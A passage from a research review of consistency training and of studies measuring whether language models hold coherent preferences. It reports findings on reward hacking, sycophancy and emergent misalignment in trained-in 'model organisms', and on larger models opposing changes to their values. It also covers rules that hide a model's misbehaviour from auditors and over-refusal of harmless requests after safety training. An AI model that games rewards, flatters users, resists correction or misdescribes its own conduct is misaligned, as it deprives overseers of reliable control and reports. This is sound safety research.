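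loss = −p log P(first outcome) − (1 − p) log P(second outcome)

Here p is the share of citizens who voted for the first outcome, and P is the probability the model in training gives to each answer. If four of the six citizens vote for the carbon tax, the loss is lowest when the model picks it two thirds of the time. A second term, a squared difference like the one in ACT, keeps the model's activations on ordinary instructions close to their original values.

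The developer influences even small details of the simulation, such as the instructions for Democratic citizens not to assume far-left views and for Republican citizens not to assume moderate ones. The resulting preferences reflect these instructions and how Llama portrays Americans, so they may differ from what a real assembly would decide.

Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions. The 2,550 test questions were new, but they used the same 373 outcomes as the 10,196 training questions. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, which gave the model plenty of evidence about where the assembly would rank it. The result is consistent with the model having learned a value for each outcome and used those values to answer new comparisons. It doesn't show whether the model would value an entirely new outcome as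 the assembly would.

Another test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire if it could save only one. Mazeika and colleagues found that the model's answer was the option with the highest estimated utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. They describe the link between utilities and answers as mostly preserved, but it was weak to begin with, and the rate fell by almost a fifth. The test also recorded only what the model said it would do.

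The loss doesn't penalise contradictions, and majority votes can be circular even if every voter is consistent. Suppose two of the six citizens rank three outcomes A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. The assembly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by four votes to two. A model that matched these vote shares perfectly, with each comparison in a separate conversation, would give circular answers a third of the time. Choosing the content of a model's preferences therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be coherent.

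A developer could address both problems by running REPAIR on the assembly's votes before training. One copy of the model could train on the repaired votes and another on the originals. Researchers could then make each copy carry out the tasks it chooses, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of circular preferences. If coherent preferences affect conduct, the first copy's actions should fit a single ranking better than the second's, including on tasks the assembly never compared.

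### Training a model to describe itself correctly

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains models for self-description consistency, or agreement between what a model says it does and what it does. The method uses reinforcement learning to put into practice an earlier proposal, also led by Itamar Pres, for using φ to score related answers together.

The model receives two prompts in separate conversations. One asks how it handles a certain kind of request, and the other is a request of that kind. Training can change the description, the behaviour or both:

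loss = λ · behaviour loss + (1 − λ) · explanation loss

Both losses are lower when φ is higher, but each changes only one kind of output. With λ = 0, which the researchers call explanation training, the model learns to describe its existing behaviour. It writes several descriptions, φ scores each one against a single response to the request, and training makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. Behaviour training, with λ = 1, instead teaches the model to act on its existing description.

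The first experiment used imaginary coins, because there the researchers could calculate φ exactly. They invented 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 10% and 90%, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write out sequences of flips for each. For 50 coins, they also taught the model to state the probability. For the other 50, it saw only flips. Explanation training then used 40 of these 50 coins and left ten for testing. The score was

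φ = [h · log p + t · log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails the model wrote, and p is the probability of heads it stated. If the model wrote 70 heads and 30 tails, stating 0.7 scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The true frequency always scores highest for a given set of flips. A further penalty kept the flips from changing, which matters because a model that wrote only heads and stated a probability of 1 would get a perfect score of 0.

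The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than giving every coin the average probability. For the ten test coins, R² against the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the correct probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so Pres and colleagues got about the same result without supplying the probabilities of the 40 training coins.

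Even with an R² of 0.64, the stated probabilities were typically off by about 15 percentage points. The estimate is also rough because it comes from ten test coins and one training run. But the model was never given a stated probability for any of those ten coins, so it had to use what it had learned from the flips to describe them accurately. This is evidence that training can improve a model's access to information about its own behaviour. It is much weaker evidence for the broad self-model that the earlier proposal predicts, and it does not involve preferences.

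### Rules for refusing requests

The second experiment used 756 requests from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow written principles. Many of the principles come from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. They range from broad aims such as minimising harm to narrow rules such as not encouraging self-harm, and they often overlap. Pres and colleagues therefore sorted the requests into ten kinds, such as those about privacy or human control over AI, and asked Llama 3.1 8B for a specific rule on each.

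No formula can determine whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of the same model with different instructions. Four favoured an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and four opposed one. Each juror gave a probability that the response followed the rule, and φ was the average of these probabilities.

To keep the model from becoming consistent by refusing everything, behaviour training included some ordinary instruction training and an extra reward for engaging with requests that the rule allowed. The table gives results for the different settings.

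| Training | Refused when its rule implied a refusal | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15.0% | 1–3% |
| Explanation only | 92% | below 15.0% | 3% |
| Explanation and behaviour | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour only | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

The first column of results shows how often the model refused new requests that a rule implied it would refuse. An outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each rule and wrote these requests. The harmful requests came from the HarmBench benchmark, and the harmless ones from real conversations. The result for harmless requests before training is a range because the paper gives two different figures.

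The paper's abstract reports results from two different models together. One learned to state more accurate rules, which produced the improvement from 36% to 92%, and the other learned to behave more safely, which cut HarmBench failures from 15.0% to 0.5%. Training stated rules and behaviour at once came close to the best result on each measure, but led to more refusals of harmless requests. Behaviour training raised such refusals to one in ten, although the abstract says they did not increase substantially.

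### Safer behaviour without accurate principles

One test suggests that behaviour training, which was meant to make the model act on its stated rules, did not do so reliably. In this test, Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, first without seeing the model's rule and then with it.

The published scores imply that the rule lowered Gemini's accuracy slightly for the original model, from 73% to about 71%. After explanation training, the rule raised accuracy from 73% to about 95%. After behaviour training, it lowered accuracy from 78.5% to about 72%, a larger drop than for the original model.

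Pres and colleagues suggest that behaviour training made the model more cautious in general, and that Gemini could predict this caution without the rule. That would explain why the rule added little information, but not why it made the predictions worse. They also acknowledge that the model may have learned to follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

Results from a comparison model support the view that the stated rules contributed little to the change in behaviour. This model was trained in a similar way, but its judge saw the request and the response without the stated rule, and decided whether the model would endorse that response. The comparison model was slightly better than the behaviour-trained model at refusing requests that its rule excluded. The researchers suggest that models may already have some usable knowledge of their own standards, and that a rule stated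 for one occasion can be narrower than those standards.

The researchers left all requests about hate speech, and all those involving children or other vulnerable people, out of the training, and the jury's scores for agreement still rose on both. However, the same jury had supplied the training reward, so any error it made in training could also have raised its scores here. Gemini's predictions are a more independent test, and by that test only the two settings that trained the explanations produced useful rules.

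### Vague and irrelevant rules

In early attempts, the model often settled on "be safe" as its rule for every kind of request. Almost any response fits that rule, because each reader can decide what counts as safe. Pres and colleagues asked for concrete criteria instead, and used jurors with opposing ethical views so that a vague rule would be less likely to satisfy them all.

A model's conduct can also avoid contradicting its stated rule because the rule covers something else. In one example, a user asks the model to read university applications and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the university's traditional values. The original model offered to help, despite its rule against discriminatory content, and the jury scored it 0. After explanation training, the model still offered to help, but its rule now mainly excluded things like instructions for suicide and recipes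 for explosives, and the jury gave it a perfect score.

Another user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects come first. The model wrote the policy both before and after explanation training. After training, its rule for requests about human control over AI listed credit card hacking, suicide methods and physical harm. The score was again perfect, even though the jurors had been instructed to reject irrelevant rules.

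The new rules are accurate in the limited sense that a careful reader would expect the model to comply with both requests, which could help an auditor find the problem. But explanation training leaves the behaviour unchanged and removes the contradiction that might have drawn attention to it. If a developer used the φ score to decide which models to check, these responses would pass.

The jury could also give a high score to a refusal that the rule did not predict. After training on both sides, the model refused the request about applicants, but the rule the paper quotes for that request concerned violent and sexual content. A refusal cannot break a rule about what the model will not write, so it scores highly whatever the rule covers.

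The researchers first asked jurors how likely a response was under the rule. The probabilities varied too little to be useful for training, so they asked instead whether the response complied. They consider this the biggest limitation of the method.

The choice of requests can leave a rule undetermined. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every request in the training data, so a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a specific one, and explanation training made its descriptions only slightly more useful. Training needs requests that the model refuses as well as ones it accepts, especially near the boundary between them. Pres and colleagues also warn that their method may miss rare behaviour. It may also discourage a model from using effective strategies that are hard to put into words, which resembles the pressure towards simple values that Ngo describes.

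### Training a stable character

Character training tries to give a model a general personality rather than make its answers agree on particular pairs of prompts. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, list it among the methods that push models towards greater coherence. Their paper is about states that resemble frustration or satisfaction and influence a model's behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. They expect such states to become more robust as models acquire more coherent goals and personalities.

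One of their experiments trained Gemma 3 27B to have a joyful personality, using a method published by Maiya and colleagues in 2025, then tested its behavior after a user had repeatedly rejected its answers. Each test gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, either in what it said, such as claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, or in what it did, such as using a tool to open a forbidden answer key.

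The original model misbehaved in 49.2% of cases after seven neutral replies and in 64.7% after seven rejections. When the character-trained model continued the same conversations, it misbehaved 29.2 percentage points less often after rejections. It also misbehaved less after neutral replies, and the gap between the two conditions shrank by 12.5 points, to about 3. Its conduct depended much less on how the user treated it, as one would expect of a model with stable preferences.

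But a stable mood could have the same effect without any change in the model's preferences. Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own solutions to mathematics problems, written in a neutral tone, and on examples of finding and fixing mistakes. This training involved no particular personality, yet it lowered misbehaviour after rejections by 16.3 points. It did not clearly reduce the gap between rejections and neutral replies, so character training may have added some stability of its own. The comparison uses only one character-training run with one model.

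The joyful model was also worse at finding mistakes. It caught 24.5% of the errors that the researchers had planted, compared with 40.5% for the original model, and it was less likely to repair a faulty step in its reasoning. This change was unintended. Some of the model's steadiness may have come from overlooking its mistakes, which left it with less to be frustrated about.

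## Measurements of whether models hold one set of preferences

The training experiments mostly scored models' answers, refusals and behavior, so they do not show whether these come from a single ranking of outcomes. Other researchers have tried to measure such a ranking directly, usually in models without special consistency training. Their results conflict, partly because they asked the models for different things.

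### Fitting a utility to choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each model each question about ten times, then asked again with the options in reverse order, and pooled the answers. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of the pairs, concentrating on those where the model's preference looked close and on outcomes with few comparisons so far.

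They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.36, and the kayak has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.64. The gap of 0.8 is divided by √1, and Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should pick the parrot in 79% of trials.

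The fitted utilities predicted held-back choices better in larger models, and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a circle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. If a model follows a ranking in each of three comparisons with probability p, its answers form a circle with probability p(1 − p), so a rate below 1% requires p to be about 0.99 or higher. But many of the comparisons were probably easy. A model that ranks an asteroid impact last and a cure for a disease near the top will rarely choose inconsistently between them, even if it has no stable preference between a parrot and a kayak.

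### Gambles, trade-offs and changes of values

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the expected-utility property, which says that the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, should equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In other questions the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should match the weighted average over the possible candidates. In both tests the gap between the two values shrank as models became more capable, but this doesn't show that any model satisfies the property exactly.

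Developers are unlikely to have chosen some of the rankings. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers say that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

The researchers measured corrigibility, a willingness to have one's values changed, by describing futures in which a model's preference had flipped. For example, a model that prefers the parrot to the kayak would come to prefer the kayak. The score is the correlation between the strength of the original preference and the utility the model assigns to the flipped future. A low score means that the more strongly a model holds a preference, the lower it ranks a future in which that preference has flipped. Scores fell as models grew, so larger models were more opposed to losing their strongest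 preferences. The researchers add that this does not show current models actively resisting such changes. The models only compared descriptions and had no chance to prevent a change.

### What averaging over order can hide

When a comparison is close, some models choose whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" again when the options swapped places. Pooling the two orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They have some evidence for this. GPT-4o consistently took the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Across many models, pooling also made the fitted utilities predict choices better.

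Pooling results from both orders also discards information. If a model picks the kayak every time it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, the pooled figure is 70%, which looks like a moderate preference. But each user presents the options in one order, and so would see a rate of either 100% or 40%. Pooling also gives 50% both for a model that picks at random and for one that always answers "A", although the second model is predictable.

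A 50–50 split could also reflect a gap in the preferences, like the one in Thornley's shutdown proposal. If GPT-4o valued $3,000 and the car equally, an offer of $3,100 should lead it to choose the money, so testing that offer would help distinguish equal value from a gap. The published example goes from $3,000 to $10,000, so it cannot distinguish them.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, varied the phrasing and labels, and inserted long software logs before the question. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Studies of models' cultural values give more reason for caution. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions: that the values surveys find belong to the model rather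 than to the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. It concludes that survey-based methods have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks. Cultural surveys differ from choices between outcomes, but any claim that a model has one set of preferences depends on the first two assumptions.

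### Making an outcome better or worse

A ranking that holds for a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to slightly different ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues. For each outcome, they built a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for example, could run from the deepest slump to the mildest. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the steps were in a clear order. The researchers kept 100 ladders and compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, ten times in each order of presentation.

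If a model prefers a mild recession to losing a job, it should also prefer an even milder recession. When a fixed outcome such as losing a job is compared with each step of a ladder of steadily better outcomes, the share of trials in which the model picks the ladder outcome should therefore never fall from one step to the next. A sequence such as 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% passes, but a single dip from 50% to 48% makes the whole sequence fail. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of sequences passed. The same models ordered the steps correctly 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly, so confusion about which step was better explains little of the failure rate.

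The 59.5% pass rate sounds worse than it is. Each sequence has six steps, so if dips occurred independently, a dip at only about 8% of steps would produce that rate. Not every dip makes the preferences circular, and a fall from 50% to 48% could be noise. A fall from 80% to 20% does make them circular, because the model prefers the better version to the worse one, the worse one to the fixed outcome, and the fixed outcome to the better version.

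The measure can also be too lenient, because a model that always chose the fixed outcome, no matter how good the ladder outcome became, would have a flat sequence and pass. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model's choices showed a statistically reliable trend along the ladder. The table gives both measures for the six models they tested with and without reasoning.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Reliable trend, no reasoning | Reliable trend, reasoning |
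|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the first measure for five of the six models, by 17 to 33 points in the GPT-5.4 family. Ajayi and colleagues take this rise as evidence that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. But reasoning lowered the second measure for all six models, so some of the gain may come from firmer choices that no longer respond to the steps. Opus 4.6 fits this explanation. It passed most often but showed reliable trends least often, and its average choices barely changed along the ladders.

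Earlier work makes the benefit of reasoning even less certain. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, asking models to reason step by step about summaries made all ten less transitive. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides models' errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. It defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, and finds that incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or series of actions. This measures mistakes, not preferences. A model that reliably pursued a harmful goal would count as coherent, as would one that made the same arithmetic mistake every time. The finding also compares longer with shorter reasoning, whereas Ajayi and colleagues compared reasoning with none. Still, a model could choose more consistently after brief reasoning and become erratic during a long task.

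The two studies of preferences also differ on whether larger models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that they were, but in the other study, the middle-sized model in the GPT-5.4 family scored highest, with and without reasoning. Three models from one family are too few to overturn a trend across 23, particularly if the developer trained the smaller ones to imitate a larger one, but they do show that size alone doesn't guarantee coherence. The lowest score in the study, 10.1% for a model with no assistant training, is hard to compare with the others because the researchers calculated that model's choices from exact probabilities instead of counting answers. Even tiny dips would therefore have counted as failures.

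Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on religion and personal freedom and the highest on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. That is plausible, but only one ladder covered religion and three covered personal freedom, too few to conclude much about either.

### Prices that do not fit one utility function

A model could rank everything consistently and still give contradictory answers about how much better one thing is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with prices in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a person's tastes and asked them to judge what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

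In some questions, the model estimated the most the person would pay for an item. In others, it estimated how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to find two offers equally good. If an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, the two kinds of answer must match. Suppose the model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the flights cost $300 and $350. The first offer is then worth $100 and the second $150, so the second could cost $50 more before the two were equal. If the model's direct estimate of that change is a $20 increase, its answers are $30 apart. If its direct estimate is a $20 decrease, the two methods recommend different flights.

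The researchers asked 300 such questions 15 times each, then looked for the set of values that best fit a model's average answers. They did this separately for nine combinations of person and product. Five models failed a test of exact consistency in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Qwen may have failed less often because its answers varied too much for the test to detect every contradiction. It also had the largest error on hotels, so it is not necessarily more consistent than the others.

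The typical error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments but 18.9–44.9% for hotels. When the researchers compared the two kinds of question pair by pair, 42–88% of the comparisons showed a reliable mismatch, depending on the model. The mismatch clearly reversed the preferred offer in only 2–13%, so most of the contradictions were about amounts and didn't change which offer the model preferred.

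These answers describe somebody else's preferences, so they cannot show whether the model has one set of its own. A model with consistent preferences could still misjudge what another person would pay. What people say they would pay also depends on how they are asked, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the model's. The test also assumes that money is worth the same to the person at every price, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget.

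The study shows that a model can give different numbers for the same description depending on the question. Anyone who asks a model to put numbers on its own preferences would need to check for the same problem. An assistant that uses these estimates to shop for a user could also choose differently depending on how its software phrases the question.

### Preferences that do not work as incentives

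A model can have a precise ranking of outcomes that doesn't affect what it does. In the writing experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, models wrote no better when a sponsor promised an outcome they ranked highly. Across 8,400 pairs of texts, the likely range for the win rate of texts written for the favoured outcome was 48.7–53.6%, so any average advantage was probably below four percentage points.

The researchers checked several other explanations. If the promised outcomes were too weak as incentives, larger differences in utility should have produced larger effects, but they did not. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. While texts written for favoured outcomes did no better than the baseline, a direct appeal to do well easily beat it, so the models had room to improve. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no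 difference either.

Some of the promised outcomes were lives saved in different countries, and comparisons between such outcomes led to the alarming trade-offs in GPT-4o. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a worrying ranking is not necessarily a safety problem, because the model may not be motivated by it. But a biased ranking could do harm through a model's decisions without changing how hard it works. For example, an assistant that allocates medical supplies could favour one country while writing equally good reports about both.

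Another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, suggests that this distinction matters. As Zhou and Ackerman summarise it, models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. The rankings therefore seem to carry over to some other decisions, but not consistently to task performance. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest available models, and later ones may behave differently.

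### Why the studies disagree

The apparent conflict between Mazeika and colleagues and Ford and colleagues comes partly from the difference between asking which option is better (an ordinal question) and asking how much better it is (a cardinal question). Mazeika and colleagues never ask for an amount. They infer the distances between utilities from how often a model switches its choice, and check those distances mainly with gambles. They also look for errors that shrink with scale, while Ford and colleagues test for exact equality. A small but consistent error, such as 2% on a flight, fails Ford and colleagues' test but would look like success by Mazeika and colleagues' standard.

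Averaging explains another part. Suppose a model prefers the parrot to the kayak, the kayak to the bicycle and the parrot to the bicycle, each in 80% of trials. Its majority choices form a perfect ranking, but three single answers, one for each pair, form a cycle with no consistent ranking 16% of the time. Averages are the right measure of a model's general tendency, but a person or agent relying on a single answer may get one that differs from that tendency.

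These researchers still disagree about what counts as having a preference. Mazeika and colleagues count stated choices that a utility function can predict. Ajayi and colleagues require the choices to extend to better and worse versions of an outcome, and Zhou and Ackerman look for an effect on behaviour. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the other two, but its preferences would have to pass all three to count as unified.

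### A test before and after consistency training

A test of whether consistency training unifies preferences can use the same starting model for two copies. One copy goes through consistency training, and the other trains on the same prompts for the same time without any reward for agreement. Researchers would fit utilities to each copy's direct choices and see how well those utilities predict its behaviour elsewhere. The effect of the consistency training is

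effect = accuracy of the predictions for the trained copy − accuracy for the control

Suppose the results were as follows.

| Utilities from direct choices predict | Starting model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direct choices | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| Answers to "which is worse?" | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| Tasks the model chooses and carries out | 60% | 61% | 62% |

These invented figures illustrate surface consistency, because the training added six points on the kind of question it used and only one point on each of the others. If the training had unified the model's preferences, the gains would also appear in the last two rows, including for outcomes that were not in the training data. Noise in the model's choices limits how large those gains can be. If its task choices vary so much that even utilities fitted to them predict only 70% of them, utilities from direct questions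 are unlikely to do better.

The researchers would have to record results for each order of the options separately and predict single answers as well as averages. Otherwise, a habit of choosing the first option could look like indifference. They would also need ladders, in which an outcome gets better step by step, because a model that ranked outcomes alphabetically could score well in every row but would not respond properly to these improvements. A model whose choices had become rigid would also fail on a ladder if the test required a reliable upward trend as well as a sequence that never falls.

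Comparing the trained copy with the starting model would show which preferences had changed. Training could unify a model's preferences around a ranking that nobody wanted. It would be a warning sign of an unintended goal if outcomes such as avoiding shutdown rose in the ranking although the training data never mentioned them, or if the corrigibility score fell. To show that the model had a new goal, researchers would also need to see it make different decisions, or put in more effort, to bring about the outcomes it now ranked higher.

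Jhaveri and colleagues propose similar checks for states that resemble frustration or satisfaction. They ask whether several measures agree, whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and whether a fine-tuned model still differs from the original when both continue the same conversation. The last check would help here too, because it separates changes in the model from changes in its context. They also cite a study in which researchers made the internal activations of OLMo-2-32B, an open model, more positive or negative. The intervention had almost no effect on the model's choices before assistant training and a clear effect after DPO, so researchers can track how a link between internal states and choices develops during training.

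Parts of the test already exist. The REPAIR and utility control results both point towards surface consistency, but neither experiment measured a model's own preferences across choices and actions with a matched control. None of the BCT, ACT, REPAIR or Self-CTRL papers reports the full comparison, though another group may have made it.

Interest in training on such measures is growing. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their ladders could provide a reward for making agents more coherent, but leave this to future work. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on Dutch books, which are series of bets that exploit incoherent choices. A developer who trains on either measure will need a different one to test the model, because a model rewarded for climbing ladders smoothly should do so whether or not anything else about it changes.

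## Experiments on models with known misbehaviour

To test whether consistency training strengthens a model's faults, researchers need models whose faults are known and easy to measure. Africa and Mani, both at the UK AI Security Institute, built such models by training a fault into each one. They then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. Researchers call a model with a deliberate fault a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

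### Four faults and seven methods

The study used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the first phase, each copy of a model acquired one of four faults.

| Fault | Training that produced it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of cheating on small tasks, such as code that works only on the known test cases | 24 tasks with an opportunity to cheat |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world |
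| Spurious correlation | About 2,000 restaurant reviews in which a mention of "ambiance" went with a positive rating | 4,279 reviews that break this pattern |
| Sycophancy | About 20 divisor problems in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it | Divisor problems in which the user's answer is wrong |

The researchers trained each of the five smaller models five times per fault, with different random seeds, and each of the two 70-billion-parameter models once per fault. With four faults, this gave 108 model organisms. After this training, the models were on average sycophantic in 78% of test cases, cheated in 76%, followed the spurious pattern in 40% and gave misaligned responses in 18%. The last figure measures emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads from a narrow kind of training to unrelated topics.

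In the second phase, each organism produced pseudo-labels for new prompts using one of five methods. Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one the model assigns the highest average log-probability per token. Diverse decoding generates three responses in different ways, and a separate ranking model selects one. Multi-view consistency prompts the model for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and a structured answer, and keeps the plain answer if it agrees with at least one of the others. In self-refinement, the model improves its own draft. In self-rewarding, it scores its own response and adds the score to the training text.

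In the third phase, the researchers trained the organism on its pseudo-labels and measured the fault again. The other two methods, BCT and ACT, instead of pseudo-labels use pairs of prompts, one with a cue and one without.

### How often the faults fell

The results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani mainly report how often a fault became less frequent. The averages in the table below are in percentage points and cover only the smaller models.

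| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Average change, five pseudo-label methods | Average change, ACT | Average change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but its percentages are based on 682. The 602 figure includes 80 runs for ACT and BCT combined, while the detailed results list 80 for each.

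ACT and BCT produced much of the improvement in reward hacking. Reward hacking fell in 39 of their 40 runs, but in only 72 of the 135 runs (53%) with pseudo-labels. Sycophancy did not necessarily rise in the 75% of runs where it did not fall, because those runs include any in which it stayed the same.

Most of the average rise in sycophancy with pseudo-labels came from one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training as an assistant. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points, while that of the assistant-trained Instruct version fell by 0.2 points. The average rise across all five smaller models was only 4.2 points, so the four besides the base Llama changed by well under one point on average.

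Africa and Mani conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard part of assistant training, strongly protects models against this effect. Their evidence is one pair of models. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B also appear to be base models, yet they and GPT-OSS-20B together show an average rise of only about half a point. Starting rates varied widely, so some of these models may already have agreed with every wrong answer, leaving no room for an increase in sycophancy on this test.

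### What choosing the highest score can do

Some consistency methods generate several candidate responses and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a proposition about when this makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the share of candidates with score s that are faulty. If the candidates are independent, then

probability that the chosen response is faulty = E[η(highest score)]

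where E is the average over the sets of candidates that the model might produce. Taking the best of several candidates pushes the highest score up. If η rises with the score, the chosen response is therefore faulty at least as often as a random one, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. If η falls with the score, the choice makes faults rarer.

Suppose half of a model's candidates score high, and 60% of those are faulty, compared with 20% of the rest. A random candidate is then faulty 40% of the time. If the highest-scoring of three candidates is chosen, the probability that at least one scores high is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so the chosen candidate is faulty with probability 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.55, or 55%. More candidates would raise this rate towards a limit of 60%. If the two fault rates were swapped, choosing the best of three would lower the rate from 40% to 25%.

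Before any training, a developer can use this as a check by scoring a sample of responses and seeing whether the high-scoring ones are faulty more often than the rest.

### Why the scores explain little of the change

The scores were only weakly related to the faults. For most combinations of method, model and fault, η varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores. With diverse decoding on the 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model, for example, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56%. If that rate rose steadily with the score, choosing the highest-scoring of three candidates would add only about two points. Yet reward hacking in the two 70-billion-parameter models rose by 23 points on average.

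The only clear exception was reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the highest-scoring candidates were faulty less often. The paper calls this slope consistent with amplification, but the proposition predicts a decrease, and reward hacking in that model fell by 14.9 points on average.

Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 for Llama 3.1 8B. Self-confidence lowered reward hacking by 17.1% with one candidate, when there was nothing to choose between, and by 9.8% with sixteen. These are probably relative changes, because the 39% fall reported for a related experiment is larger than the 22.8% of cases in which the model cheated at the start. If so, the two reductions are about four and two percentage points, and such a small difference in one model could be noise.

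The researchers therefore favour another explanation, a shift in the training distribution. The pseudo-labels as a whole differ from what the model would normally produce, whichever candidate wins, and training moves the model towards them. The researchers measure this shift as the divergence KL(Q ‖ P), where Q is the distribution of pseudo-labels and P is the model's own distribution of responses.

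A control experiment supports part of this explanation. In greedy self-training, the model writes one response to each prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and trains on it without scoring, revision or filtering. This lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, so training on the model's own output may account for much of what the pseudo-label methods achieved on those faults. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, whereas it rose by an average of 4.2 under the five methods. Africa and Mani infer that scoring and selection drive the rise in sycophancy.

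Several results weaken that inference. The two largest rises with pseudo-labels came from self-refinement (+7.8) and self-rewarding (+6.0), neither of which chooses between candidates. Diverse decoding, which does choose between them, lowered sycophancy by 1.7 points on average. Greedy self-training also looks less harmless by the paper's main measure, since sycophancy fell in only 30% of its runs. When the researchers matched runs by model and seed, only multi-view consistency had a clearly worse effect on sycophancy than the control.

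A further experiment used an independent reward model to choose the best response, as many developers' training pipelines do. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though it rose by just 1.5 points on average.

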